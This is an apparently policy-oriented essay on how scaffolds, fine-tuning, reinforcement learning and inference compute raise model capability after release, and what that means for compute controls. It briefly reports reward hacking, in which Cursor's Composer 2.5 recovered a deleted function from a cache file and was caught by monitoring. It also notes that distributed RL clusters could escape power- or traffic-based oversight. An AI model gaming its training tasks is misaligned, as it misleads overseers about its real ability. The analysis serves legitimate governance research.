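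All these figures compare a model's best scaffold with its worst, so they overstate what a competent user would gain over a sensible default. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares scaffolds that were all reasonably good. METR, a research organisation, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task (in human working time) that it completes about half the time. It tested Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and in Anthropic's Claude Code, and GPT-5 in Codex and in METR's own Triframe scaffold, where copies of the model propose and rate each action. When METR resampled the results many times, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of samples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Allowing Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result. METR points out that people mostly use these products interactively, checking the agent's work as it goes, while its tests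 run without a user.

In *AgencyBench* (2026), however, the same Claude model, Opus 4.5, performed 20.5% better in Anthropic's agent software than in the benchmark's general-purpose scaffold. Ten scenarios are too few for a precise estimate, but the paper suggests that Anthropic had trained the model to work well with Anthropic's tools. If so, some of the software's apparent benefit came from that training, and an outsider who copied the software for another model would gain less. Two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-4.6 and MiniMax-M2, gained 10.6% and 8.6% from the same software, but the paper says their developers may have trained them for it too.

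The answer also depends on the benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how consistently different scaffolds rank the same models. Agreement was 0.852 on an earlier version of the research-code benchmark and 0.151 on a web-browsing test, though both estimates have wide margins of error. A scaffold could also change which tasks a model solved without raising its overall score, so an unchanged overall score doesn't rule out a gain on one dangerous task. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score on customer-service tasks by up to 27 points, but there were only 15 tasks, so this was a difference of four tasks.

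The evidence supports a gain of roughly 15 to 30 points from replacing a poor scaffold with a good one on coding or research tasks. Replacing a good general scaffold with a specialised product may add nothing. Starace notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two models in its earlier work. That much work is feasible for a company and possible for a capable small group.

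### Small budgets in cybersecurity

Cybersecurity is well suited to cheap improvement because a program can often check whether an attempt succeeded. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) measured what a determined user could achieve with an open-weight coding model of 32 billion weights, eight hours on a single H100 chip, and no help from stronger models or outside experts. The agent could make more or longer attempts, revise its prompts or workflow, or train on its own successful solutions.

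Within that budget, performance rose by more than 40% relative to the starting point. The test set had only 36 tasks, which came from a competition for high-school students and were much easier than attacking a defended network. Even so, eight chip-hours cost $16 at the $2 rate used earlier, and no system for monitoring large training runs would detect a run that small.

The self-written coding puzzles in the table also relied on training on successful solutions. The model writes many solutions, a program discards those that fail, and a short fine-tuning run on the rest makes the successful patterns more likely. Davidson and colleagues describe a related experiment in which a small model learned from a larger model's solutions. Fine-tuning on solutions that a program had checked raised the small model's score from 7.5% to 38.2%, while unchecked solutions raised it only to 21.5%. Pathogen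 design has no equally quick and cheap check, because a real test requires laboratory work, so the same budget would probably buy less improvement there.

In *SelfOp*, Ullah, Kaya and colleagues (2026) improved agents without changing the weights or the scaffold. The model attempts fewer than 200 practice tasks, then uses the records of its attempts to identify which of its written instructions caused the failures. It revises those instructions and its reference notes, keeping only changes that several tasks support. They tested the method on CyberGym, where an agent has to reproduce known flaws in real software.

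| Model | Original instructions | Its own improved instructions | The other model's improved instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 38% | 55% | 65% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49% | 67.5% | 62% |

With its own improved instructions, the smaller model overtook the unimproved larger one, much as Toolformer overtook GPT-3. The larger model regained its lead once Ullah and colleagues improved it too. The smaller model did better still with instructions written by GPT-5.4, finishing 2.5 points behind the improved GPT-5.4, compared with an original gap of 11 points. Because these instructions are ordinary text, anyone with access to a strong model can have it write them, then pass them to someone with a weaker model without copying any weights.

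### Do better models absorb these gains?

If better models made scaffolds unnecessary, a developer's own tests would show nearly everything its model could do. This has partly happened for simple aids. According to Goemans and colleagues, standard tools and prompting methods are now so common that they no longer change a model's risk much. The shrinking difference on SWE-bench is consistent with this.

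Starace registered a prediction that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds, then tested it. On the easier questions, the prediction held for Anthropic's models. The difference between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7, the most capable of the three. On the harder questions, the differences were 26, 22 and 28 points, so the most capable model gained at least as much as the others. Opus probably gained little on the easier questions partly because it already answered about 83% of them correctly with ReAct, which left little room for improvement. The difference for GPT-5.5 on the harder questions was only 6 points, so the pattern doesn't extend to every developer's models.

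In the CyberGym experiment, the stronger model gained about as much as the weaker one. GPT-5.4 gained 18.5 points from its own improved instructions and GPT-5.4-mini gained 17, roughly doubling the odds of success in both cases. Davidson and colleagues had found earlier examples of larger models gaining more. Step-by-step prompting helped larger models more than small ones, and the smallest versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use tools.

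Goemans and colleagues try to reconcile these findings. They expect simple aids to help less as models improve, while complex systems, with many tools and long chains of action, may help more because only a capable model can use them well. They cite the system that a Chinese state-sponsored group built around Claude Code for espionage in 2025. That case demonstrates a capable system, but without a comparison to a weaker model in the same scaffold, it can't show that complex systems help better models more. The experiments support only a weaker conclusion, that gains shrink on tasks a model has nearly mastered and can remain large on tasks it still finds difficult, which are usually the ones that matter to developers worried about dangerous abilities.

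### Inference, systems and asset gains

Goemans and colleagues divide improvements that don't come from the base model into three types. *Inference gain* comes from using more computing power when the model runs, for instance by letting it reason for longer. *Systems gain* comes from scaffolds, tools, prompts and fine-tuning for a narrow purpose, and covers most of the experiments above. *Asset gain* comes from combining a model with something its developer doesn't have, such as specialised hardware or a state's classified data. Real systems often combine several types; an agent that looks for software flaws might use a scaffold to recognise them and extra computing power to test many possibilities.

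The types of gain matter for control because they depend on resources held by different people. Inference gain requires chips, so chip owners have some power over it. Systems gain mostly requires knowledge, which is much harder to restrict. Asset gain is limited to those who hold the asset, often a state.

How much capability a model gains from classified data and other restricted assets is largely unknown. Goemans and colleagues, citing a 2023 paper by Davidson and colleagues, note that specialised data can improve performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pretraining. But the estimates of that size in the 2023 paper came from cleaned scientific papers and human feedback on following instructions. None involved restricted assets, so the figure is weak evidence of what a state could achieve with them.

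Critics of the focus on these gains reply that the base model still limits how capable a system can become. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that the best-known successes, including Big Sleep's discovery of a software flaw, used models at or near the frontier. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) describes it as difficult to build a scaffold that lifts a weak model past a substantially stronger one on a hard benchmark. It finds that a new scaffold changes models' scores but roughly preserves their ranking. Epoch AI points out that even reasoning training needs a strong pretrained model. Control over the best base models would therefore preserve most of their holders' advantage.

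Goemans and colleagues accept that controls on models remain useful, but argue that cheap improvements raise the level of capability that is widely available, so more people can reach a dangerous level even if the frontier stays ahead. This argument is strong when the danger depends on reaching a fixed level of ability, and weaker when it depends on a contest with a rival who can use the same techniques.

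If the cost of training a given capability falls by a factor of 4.2 a year, as estimated earlier, an enhancement with a compute-equivalent gain of 5 matches about 13 months of that decline, and a gain of 20 matches about 25 months. This comparison is only a rough guide, because the gains come from narrow tests of old models and nobody has established comparable figures for the most dangerous tasks.

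Almost no one can control cheap enhancement as it happens, because it leaves no visible sign and has many substitutes. But the developer can control who gets the base model, and can allow for later improvements when deciding whether to release it. Davidson and colleagues recommend a "safety buffer", in which protective measures begin before tests show dangerous capabilities. They cite Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of attempts, and a threshold as reached once the model passed half the tasks.

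Nobody knows how large the buffer should be, because it's unclear how much a model can later be improved. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers ask what an actor with given resources could get from the model in a given time. The answer matters most when weights are open or stolen. A company that hosts its model can monitor customers and restrict them when someone discovers a better scaffold, but it can't restrict a copy running on someone else's computer. Eli and Joel therefore argue that any assessment of releasing or losing weights should include the enhancements people will add afterwards.

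## Has post-training become too expensive to count as cheap elicitation?

At first, reinforcement learning for reasoning took almost as little compute as the tools and fine-tuning that Davidson and colleagues measured in 2023. The best-known example is OpenAI's o1, from 2024. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI built it from GPT-4o and added less than 10% to the compute used for pretraining. At its strongest setting, o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. On the hardest MATH problems, the score rose from 50% to 95%. Epoch AI argues that using the same compute for more pretraining would have barely raised GPT-4o's scores. But o1 also reasons at length before it answers, so part of the gain came from extra inference compute.

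The Chinese company DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to a base model without first showing it worked examples. Over 8,000 training steps, the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, rose from 10% to 71%. This training took about a fifth as much compute as pretraining the base model. If the base model cost $6.8 million, as Kimi K2's did, a fifth would be $1.4 million, which is more than most small groups could spend.

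Developers then quickly increased this kind of training. Epoch AI found that the compute used for it was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute grew four- to fivefold a year. If it starts at 10% of pretraining compute, one tenfold increase makes the two stages equal, and any further growth takes as much compute as additional pretraining runs.

### Reinforcement learning's share of compute

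*Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) presents estimates of how OpenAI and Anthropic use their combined compute, made by SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches the chip and AI industries. Pretraining falls from 67% of that compute in the first quarter of 2024 to 7% in the last quarter of 2026, while post-training rises from 5% to 55%. The later quarters are projections. The figures cover all of the companies' compute, including experiments and serving users, so they don't imply that post-training used eight times as much compute as pretraining in any one model.

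Spending on pretraining can also rise while its share falls. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's compute bill at an annual rate of nearly $40 billion. If the combined shares applied to Anthropic alone, its annual pretraining bill would have grown since 2023 from about $290 million to $2.8 billion, and its annual post-training bill from about $20 million to $22 billion.

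Companies differ widely in how much they rely on post-training. Kourabi and Patel estimated in *RL Environments and RL for Science* (January 2026) that the Chinese developer Qwen was spending about 5% as much compute on post-training as on pretraining, and that Google had spent less than that on Gemini 2.5 Pro. At the other extreme, they report that OpenAI used GPT-4o as the base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, so that post-training alone drove 18 months of improvement.

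Reusing a base in this way may explain why the industry figures differ so much from research on how best to divide a budget. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) gives pretraining the largest share when a developer pays for every stage of one model. In experiments on small models, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that the best share for reinforcement learning grew with the budget, from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million weights. But a company that trains several models from one base pays for pretraining only once and for reinforcement learning every time, and one that downloads its base pays only for the later stages.

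Reinforcement learning is expensive because the model has to produce complete attempts before anyone can grade them. Lambert cites data from Microsoft's AI division in which the median attempt took 7 minutes for mathematics and science problems and 93 minutes for software engineering, where the model took 249 turns. Other models often grade the results, which uses more compute. Each operation also takes more chip time, because generating text uses chips less efficiently. Epoch AI assumes only 5 to 20% utilisation for reinforcement learning. At the midpoint of that range, the same number of operations takes twice as many chip-hours as in pretraining.

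### How Cursor trained Composer

The clearest public example of how much training a developer can add to someone else's base is Cursor, an American company that built its coding model, Composer 2, on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Cursor released Composer 2 in March 2026 without naming the base, and confirmed it after users noticed references to Kimi. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026), a Cursor vice-president said that about a quarter of the final model's compute came from the base and the rest from Cursor's own training. Composer 2.5 followed in May on the same base. Creeta's *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend* cites Cursor's launch graphic as showing that about 85% of the model's compute went into Cursor's training, and *Model Drop* (2026) gives the same share.

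If the base accounts for a share *b* of the total, the added training is (1 − *b*)/*b* times the base's compute:

- Composer 2: 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 times the base
- Composer 2.5: 0.85 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 5.7 times the base

The multiples are sensitive to rounding. If the base accounted for 20% of Composer 2's total training compute, the added training would be 4 times the base, and at 30% it would be 2.3 times. Even the lowest multiple is far too large to count as low-compute elicitation, since teaching Toolformer to use tools took a thousandth of its base's compute.

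K2.5 is the same size as K2, whose pretraining took 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If K2.5 took at least that much, Cursor added at least 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to make Composer 2 and 1.7 × 10²⁵ to make Composer 2.5. At K2's estimated cost per operation, this compute would cost $20 million for Composer 2 and $39 million for Composer 2.5. If all of Composer 2.5's added training ran at the lower utilisation typical of reinforcement learning, it would have cost closer to $77 million, although Cursor's newer chips probably lowered the cost.

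The added training had two phases. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the first as continued pretraining, in which the model kept predicting text, now mostly code. Most of this used passages of 32,000 tokens. Cursor then trained the model on passages of up to 256,000 tokens and finished with a short round of supervised fine-tuning on coding tasks. Although this phase uses the same method as pretraining, it counts as post-training here because it starts from a finished model. The percentages for both Composer models combine this phase with reinforcement learning, so they don't show reinforcement learning's share alone.

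In the reinforcement learning phase, the model worked on coding tasks in simulated Cursor sessions, with the same tools it would have in the product. Later in the run, Cursor gave it more of the harder tasks. When an attempt grew too long for the model's context window, the model summarised its progress and continued from the summary. The final reward also applied to these summaries, so the model learned to write ones that helped it finish the task.

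The table gives Cursor's test results, with the developers' own published scores in brackets where they differ. The first Terminal-Bench figure for Claude comes from the benchmark's public leaderboard.

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 (73.0) | 47.3 (50.8) |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 (77.8) | 58.0 (65.4) |
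| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 (75.1) |

Composer 2 beat its base model by 25 points on CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' coding sessions. The tasks are realistic, with short, vague requests and a median of 181 changed lines of code, but they closely match what Cursor trained the model to do. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which tests bug fixing in several programming languages, the gain was 8.6 points by Cursor's measurement but only 0.7 points against Moonshot's published score for the base model. The gain on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, was 11 to 14 points.

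Composer 2.5 also came close to the leading models of its time in independent tests. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports a score of 63 on a coding index from Artificial Analysis, against 67 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 65 for GPT-5.5, each in its developer's own software at its highest setting. A task cost $0.44 with Composer 2.5 in its fast mode and $4.14 with Opus.

### What Composer proves about controlling pretraining

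Once Moonshot had published K2.5, no restriction on pretraining could have kept Cursor from starting with a strong model. Using a few times the base model's training compute, Cursor then came close to the frontier in a commercially important field.

A limit on large training runs of every kind could still have applied to Cursor. Over 100 days, Composer 2.5's added training would need roughly 8,000 chips of the kind Moonshot used for K2, or 16,000 if we assume the lower utilisation of reinforcement learning. Clusters of that size would draw about 10 to 20 megawatts and are larger than the one in the earlier K2 example.

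Reinforcement learning is easier to divide among sites than pretraining, though, because much of the work consists of generating attempts. Cursor generated them on separate clusters in the United States and Europe that had no direct connection to the training cluster. After each training step, these clusters downloaded the changes to the weights through ordinary cloud storage. Compression reduced the changes to a few gigabytes for a model with a trillion weights. An overseer who looked only at power use or network traffic would probably struggle to tell such a cluster from one that serves customers.

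Cursor also depended on other companies. Willison (2026) quotes Moonshot's statement that Cursor used K2.5 through Fireworks AI, a hosting company, under an authorised commercial partnership. Fireworks also ran the model during reinforcement learning. A government with authority over such suppliers could interrupt this kind of project even though the weights are public.

The quality of the base model still mattered. Cursor gave a smaller model three different amounts of continued pretraining, followed by identical reinforcement learning. The versions that predicted code better before reinforcement learning earned higher rewards after it. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the company is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. This suggests that further post-training of K2.5 could not deliver the same improvement.

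Coding also suits this approach unusually well because, as in cybersecurity, programs can check many of the answers, and Cursor's product gives the company data on how programmers work. Composer is therefore strong evidence that a company can add expert coding ability to a public base model, but weaker evidence that it could do the same in fields where feedback is slow or scarce.

### Does reinforcement learning sharpen old abilities or add new ones?

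Researchers test this by comparing two measures. Average success is the share of single attempts that succeed. Best-of-K success is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in K attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ

At a success rate of 5%, the chance is 56% with 16 attempts and 96% with 64.

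Training can raise a model's average success rate while reducing the number of problems it can solve given many attempts. Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems in 5% of its attempts. Training raises the rate to 90% on 70 of them, but the model loses the ability to solve the other 30. Average success rises from 5% to 63%. With 64 attempts per problem, however, the base model solves about 96 problems and the trained model only 70.

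Several research groups reported a milder version of this pattern in 2025. Reinforcement learning raised average success, but base models caught up when given many attempts. The researchers concluded that training mostly concentrates a model's attempts on solutions it could already find, making the attempts less varied. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* later supported this conclusion. In its larger models, average success kept rising during reinforcement learning, while the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts stayed nearly flat or fell slightly.

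Composer 2's average and best-of-K success, by contrast, both rose throughout reinforcement learning, on CursorBench and on a separate set of tasks. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush takes this as a sign that the model learned new ways to solve problems. Long coding tasks may leave more room for such learning than school mathematics does, because the model has to explore unfamiliar code, run tests and recover from mistakes.

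As with the agents in *KARL*, the result doesn't settle the question, because a rare ability can look absent when K is small. If training raises the success rate on a problem from 0.1% to 5%, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts rises from 1.6% to 56%, even though the model could already solve the problem before training.

The chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic have a related disagreement over pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most other methods harness intelligence that comes from pretraining, and proposes loss as a shared measure of progress at OpenAI and its competitors. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replies for Anthropic that loss leaves out whatever reinforcement learning contributes.

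Anthropic's internal index of general ability supports Kaplan's point. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149. *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026) adds that GPT-4.5 scored only 137 despite a lower loss (0.876, against about 0.903 for the other two). Better pretraining therefore added 10 points to GPT-4o's score, while reinforcement learning on an older base added 22.

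These scores show how much post-training can add, but not whether it sharpens existing abilities or creates new ones, because the index doesn't measure what GPT-4o could do in thousands of attempts. Pretraining also still matters. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025.

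### Is reinforcement learning an inefficient use of compute?

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that post-training has become too expensive to count as cheap elicitation. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) sets out his reasoning in terms of information. During pretraining, a model is shown the correct token after each prediction. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits of information. A partly trained model can already guess much of this, so Ord estimates that it gains about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining.

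In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail grade, the model may write thousands of tokens before it learns whether it succeeded. If its chance of success is *p*, the grade provides this many bits:

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

A pass/fail grade provides at most 1 bit of information, when the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 90% it provides 0.47 bits, and at 99% only 0.08, because the result is more predictable. An attempt at a hard reasoning problem might take 10,000 tokens, and a long agent task might take a million, so the grade provides at most 0.0001 bits per token for the first and 0.000001 for the second. By this measure, pretraining provides tens of thousands to millions of times as much information per token.

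Ord acknowledges that these are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that some information is more useful than the rest. Whether a proof works, for example, matters more than the exact wording of a hasty online comment. Graders can also give partial credit, which provides more than one bit. Cursor went further with Composer 2.5 by inserting written hints where the model had made mistakes, which gave it feedback on individual steps as well as on the result.

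According to Ord, reinforcement learning teaches narrow skills in depth, while pretraining improves a model across thousands of subjects at once. This is how he explains the large gains of o1 and R1-Zero, which might seem to refute the argument. He expects progress from reinforcement learning to carry over less to subjects that developers didn't train for. Composer gained most on the tasks closest to its training, which is consistent with this. However, all three of its benchmarks test coding, so they provide little evidence about transfer to other subjects.

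Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) examines another of Ord's arguments, based on OpenAI's published charts for o1. On AIME, using 100 times as much inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33% to 66%, roughly half as many points. Matching the gain from inference would therefore take two successive 100-fold increases in reinforcement learning compute, or 10,000 times as much.

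Epoch AI agrees that extra inference is often the cheaper way to improve results on tasks a model can already solve. But it doubts the 10,000-fold figure, because OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axis and the charts contain few points. Training methods also differ in efficiency. In one comparison at much smaller scale, an improved method gained more than twice as much from each increase in compute as an older one. And OpenAI had little reason to economise on reinforcement learning while it was a small part of the total cost. Epoch AI adds that reinforcement learning lets models do some tasks that no amount of inference compute would have made possible before, mainly by teaching them to use longer chains of work well.

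Epoch AI's objections are enough to reject 10,000 as a planning figure. They are weaker against Ord's argument about information, which explains why reinforcement learning needs so much compute for longer tasks.

### The cost of tasks to train on

Pretraining could draw on the public internet, but reinforcement learning needs environments, which are simulated workplaces with tasks to attempt and a way to grade the results. Kourabi and Patel report that a working copy of a website, where agents can practise ordering food or booking a car, often costs about $20,000. OpenAI has bought hundreds of them, and at that price 500 would cost $10 million. More than 35 companies have started selling environments. SemiAnalysis estimates that AI laboratories will spend more than $10 billion on data in 2026 and that a single good software-engineering task can cost over $10,000 (许, *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*).

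Developers can also generate coding tasks automatically. One public project started with 450,000 proposed changes to open-source programs and got 21,336 usable tasks by keeping only those where existing tests could distinguish a correct solution from a failed one. DeepSeek used 24,667 tasks from public code to train its V3.2 model. At $10,000 each, these tasks would have cost about $247 million. For Composer 2.5, Cursor removed features from working programs and had the model rebuild them. It used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it had for Composer 2.

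Quality is harder to automate. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the industry for *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments* and found that reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task properly, was a leading concern. Cursor's Composer 2.5 once recovered a deleted function's definition from a leftover cache file instead of working it out. Cursor caught this with monitoring tools, but a team without them could pay for a long training run that mostly taught its model to cheat.

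Suppliers and governments can only partly restrict access to environments. Many suppliers sell to laboratories under exclusive contracts, and most have fewer than 20 employees and no more than three customers, so a government could require them to check their buyers. But Kourabi and Patel believe that Surge, a large American data supplier, also sells to Moonshot and Z.ai, and the company Prime Intellect publishes its environments openly. Environments are software, so anyone who owns or copies one can reuse it for every later model.

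### What each view implies for control

If reinforcement learning mainly makes existing abilities more reliable, the base model limits what later training can achieve. Controls on pretraining, or on the release of base models, then remain effective until someone publishes a strong base model. Testers could estimate the risk of later training by giving the model many attempts at a dangerous task. One success in 64 attempts would be a warning, because reinforcement learning might make success routine.

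If reinforcement learning adds new abilities, such tests can miss what a well-funded company will later get from the same weights. Large post-training runs would then need the same oversight as pretraining. A limit on pretraining loss would be a poor substitute, since it could have blocked GPT-4.5 while still allowing the more capable o3. Lorica reports that Anthropic is also concerned that such a limit would encourage developers to rely more on reinforcement learning.

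Ord's view is more encouraging for control in one respect. If training mostly produces the skills that developers choose to train, dangerous abilities are less likely to appear by accident, and someone who wants one has to assemble suitable tasks and pay for a long training run, both of which an overseer could look for. But if Epoch AI is right that methods are improving quickly, the delay caused by this expense will shrink over time, as it does with pretraining.

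Low compute totals for frontier models also worry some supporters of compute controls. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) cites Anthropic's disclosure that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including reinforcement learning, and argues that clusters too small for international monitoring might soon be enough to train dangerous models. A run of that size would still need about 47,000 chips of the type used for K2 for 100 days, even at pretraining's higher utilisation, which means a large site but one far smaller than the biggest data centres.

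Large-scale reinforcement learning is therefore open to states with enough chips and to companies such as Cursor, which SpaceX has an option to buy for $60 billion. Lambert compares access to complete, frontier-level post-training with access to pretraining in early 2023, when few organisations outside the largest laboratories could afford it. A small group can still fine-tune a model for a few dollars, or run modest reinforcement learning like Olmo 3's extra 21 days, which cost about $226,000. It can't pay for a run like Composer's, but it can often download a model that has already been through reinforcement learning, because Moonshot and other developers publish them.

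## How much control lies in the computing power needed to run a model?

A group that downloads a finished model still needs chips to run it. If a harmful task took enough computing power, whoever controls the chips could stop people who already have the weights from carrying it out. Limits on running a model could then work even after its weights leak, when limits on training it would come too late.

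Running a model takes little computation per token. The model performs about two operations per active weight for each token it reads or writes, compared with six in training, which also involves calculating how to adjust the weights. Kimi K2 has 32.6 billion active weights, so it uses 6.5 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token, and somewhat more in long documents. Running K2 would take as much computation as pretraining it only after 46.5 trillion tokens, three times as many as it was pretrained on. That is about 465,000 long agent tasks at 100 million tokens each.

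### Longer reasoning and more attempts

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) distinguishes between sequential and parallel ways of spending extra inference compute. In sequential scaling, the model works longer on a single attempt, writing out steps, checking them and revising its answer. Each step can build on the previous ones, which suits problems whose steps must be done in order. In parallel scaling, the model makes many separate attempts, and a program, another model or a majority vote picks the answer. Some systems combine the two by exploring several lines of reasoning and continuing the most promising.

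Returns diminish in both cases. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues derive, and experiments also show, that accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, so each further gain of the same size multiplies the compute required. On a straight line drawn through OpenAI's mathematics results for o1, a 30-point improvement takes 10 times the original compute and a 60-point improvement takes 100 times.

Parallel attempts also stop helping once the model has solved every problem within its reach. If it solves a problem in 5% of attempts, going beyond 64 attempts can add only four percentage points to its chance of success. If it succeeds once in a million attempts, all 64 will almost certainly fail.

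Performance on long tasks can also stop improving as a model uses more compute. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, with up to 100 million tokens per run. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. AISI can't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the skill for a particular step or the ability to keep a long plan going. The Decoder reports that on the same test, GPT-4o levelled off early, while two of the newest models were still improving steeply past a million tokens. Better training thus lets a model benefit from more inference compute.

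### The exchange rate between inference and training

Toby Ord's essay *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), published in February of that year, offers a rule of thumb for comparing the two kinds of compute. It counts in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

The figure of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five, is a summary of earlier findings that a tenfold increase in inference compute often improves results as much as a 3- to 10-fold increase in pretraining.

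Ord applies the rule to a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that gets 10,000 times the usual inference compute, which is four orders of magnitude:

24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8

The model should perform like one trained with about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which Ord rounds up to 10²⁷. The ends of the underlying range would give 10²⁶ and 10²⁸, so the rounded figure could be off by a factor of ten in either direction.

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, use a similar rate but add a limit. They estimate that two to three extra orders of magnitude of inference compute replace about two orders of magnitude of training compute, after which most abilities level off. In mathematics and coding, five to six orders of magnitude of inference replace three to four of training. On most tasks, then, Ord's example model would stop improving near the level of a model trained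 with 10²⁶ FLOP, however much inference compute its user added.

Both estimates draw on a 2023 study that Villalobos co-wrote, so they are not independent. The study also predates models trained to reason at length. Ord expects ceilings to rise as developers learn to use more inference compute. He points to OpenAI's o3, which on one test used 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model without reaching a plateau. But raising a ceiling takes research, so someone who only buys more chips for an old model may gain little.

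Where the rule does hold, people with only a few tasks can spend far less by running a smaller model for longer than by training a larger one. At K2's estimated cost per operation, 10²⁴ FLOP of training costs $2.3 million and 6 × 10²⁶ costs $1.4 billion. If an ordinary answer takes 1,000 tokens, one that takes ten thousand times as many uses 10 million, which would cost about $5 at the price AISI estimated for GLM-5.2. A user could buy around 300 million such answers for the price of training the larger model. Legal thresholds that count only training compute would miss this kind of improvement.

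### Are weights worth less if they are expensive to run?

In his February essay, Ord argues that heavy use of inference compute makes model weights less worth stealing. He imagines that training stays at about GPT-4's level while inference compute per task grows a hundredfold. A thief would then save only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which has been falling by about a factor of four a year. The thief would still have to pay to run the model, which would be most of the total cost for anyone using it as widely as companies use the leading models.

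When an open-weight model's capability comes from pretraining, the developer has already done the computation needed to produce it, and everyone who downloads the weights benefits. When the capability comes from long reasoning, each user must supply the computing power again for every task. Long reasoning also reduces the number of copies that can run at once. Chips that could run a million copies of an ordinary model can run only 10,000 if each copy needs 100 times the compute.

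Eight months later, Ord weakened the claim in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), which expects heavy inference to reduce the value of stolen and open weights only "somewhat". The exception is someone who needs good performance on just a few tasks, such as finding information for a chemical or biological weapon, and can therefore use a lot of compute on each. In that case inference scaling increases the danger, because more models can reach the necessary level. This exception covers many of the cases that make governments worry about small groups.

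Pretraining and reinforcement learning have both improved greatly since GPT-4, but Ord's scenario also assumes that training does not improve. A thief who stole a current model's weights would save much more than the cost of training GPT-4.

### How quickly the price of a capability falls

In a reply to Ord's later writing on the same theme, Epoch AI agrees that new capabilities can be expensive to use at first but doubts that they stay expensive. It estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. At the tenfold rate, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $5,000 in a year and $500 in two.

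One of its examples is FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of them. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to do the same. Each token from the newer model cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold. Over eight months, that is equivalent to a fivefold fall in a year.

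Running a model of a given ability gets cheaper for several reasons. Smaller models learn to match older large ones, often by training on their outputs, and models learn to reason in fewer words. Better software runs the same model more cheaply, and new chips do more work per dollar. Epoch AI cautions that models below some size may never be good agents, and that small models trained on the outputs of larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in ordinary use.

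AISI's cybersecurity tests show large price differences between models of similar ability. On short tasks that both models solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, while Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, cost $15.17. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, while Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier, cost $12.50. These are developers' advertised prices, so the 45-fold difference in the second pair may partly reflect profit margins. V4-Pro also did worse than an older and weaker Claude model on the long network attack, so it was not as capable on every kind of task.

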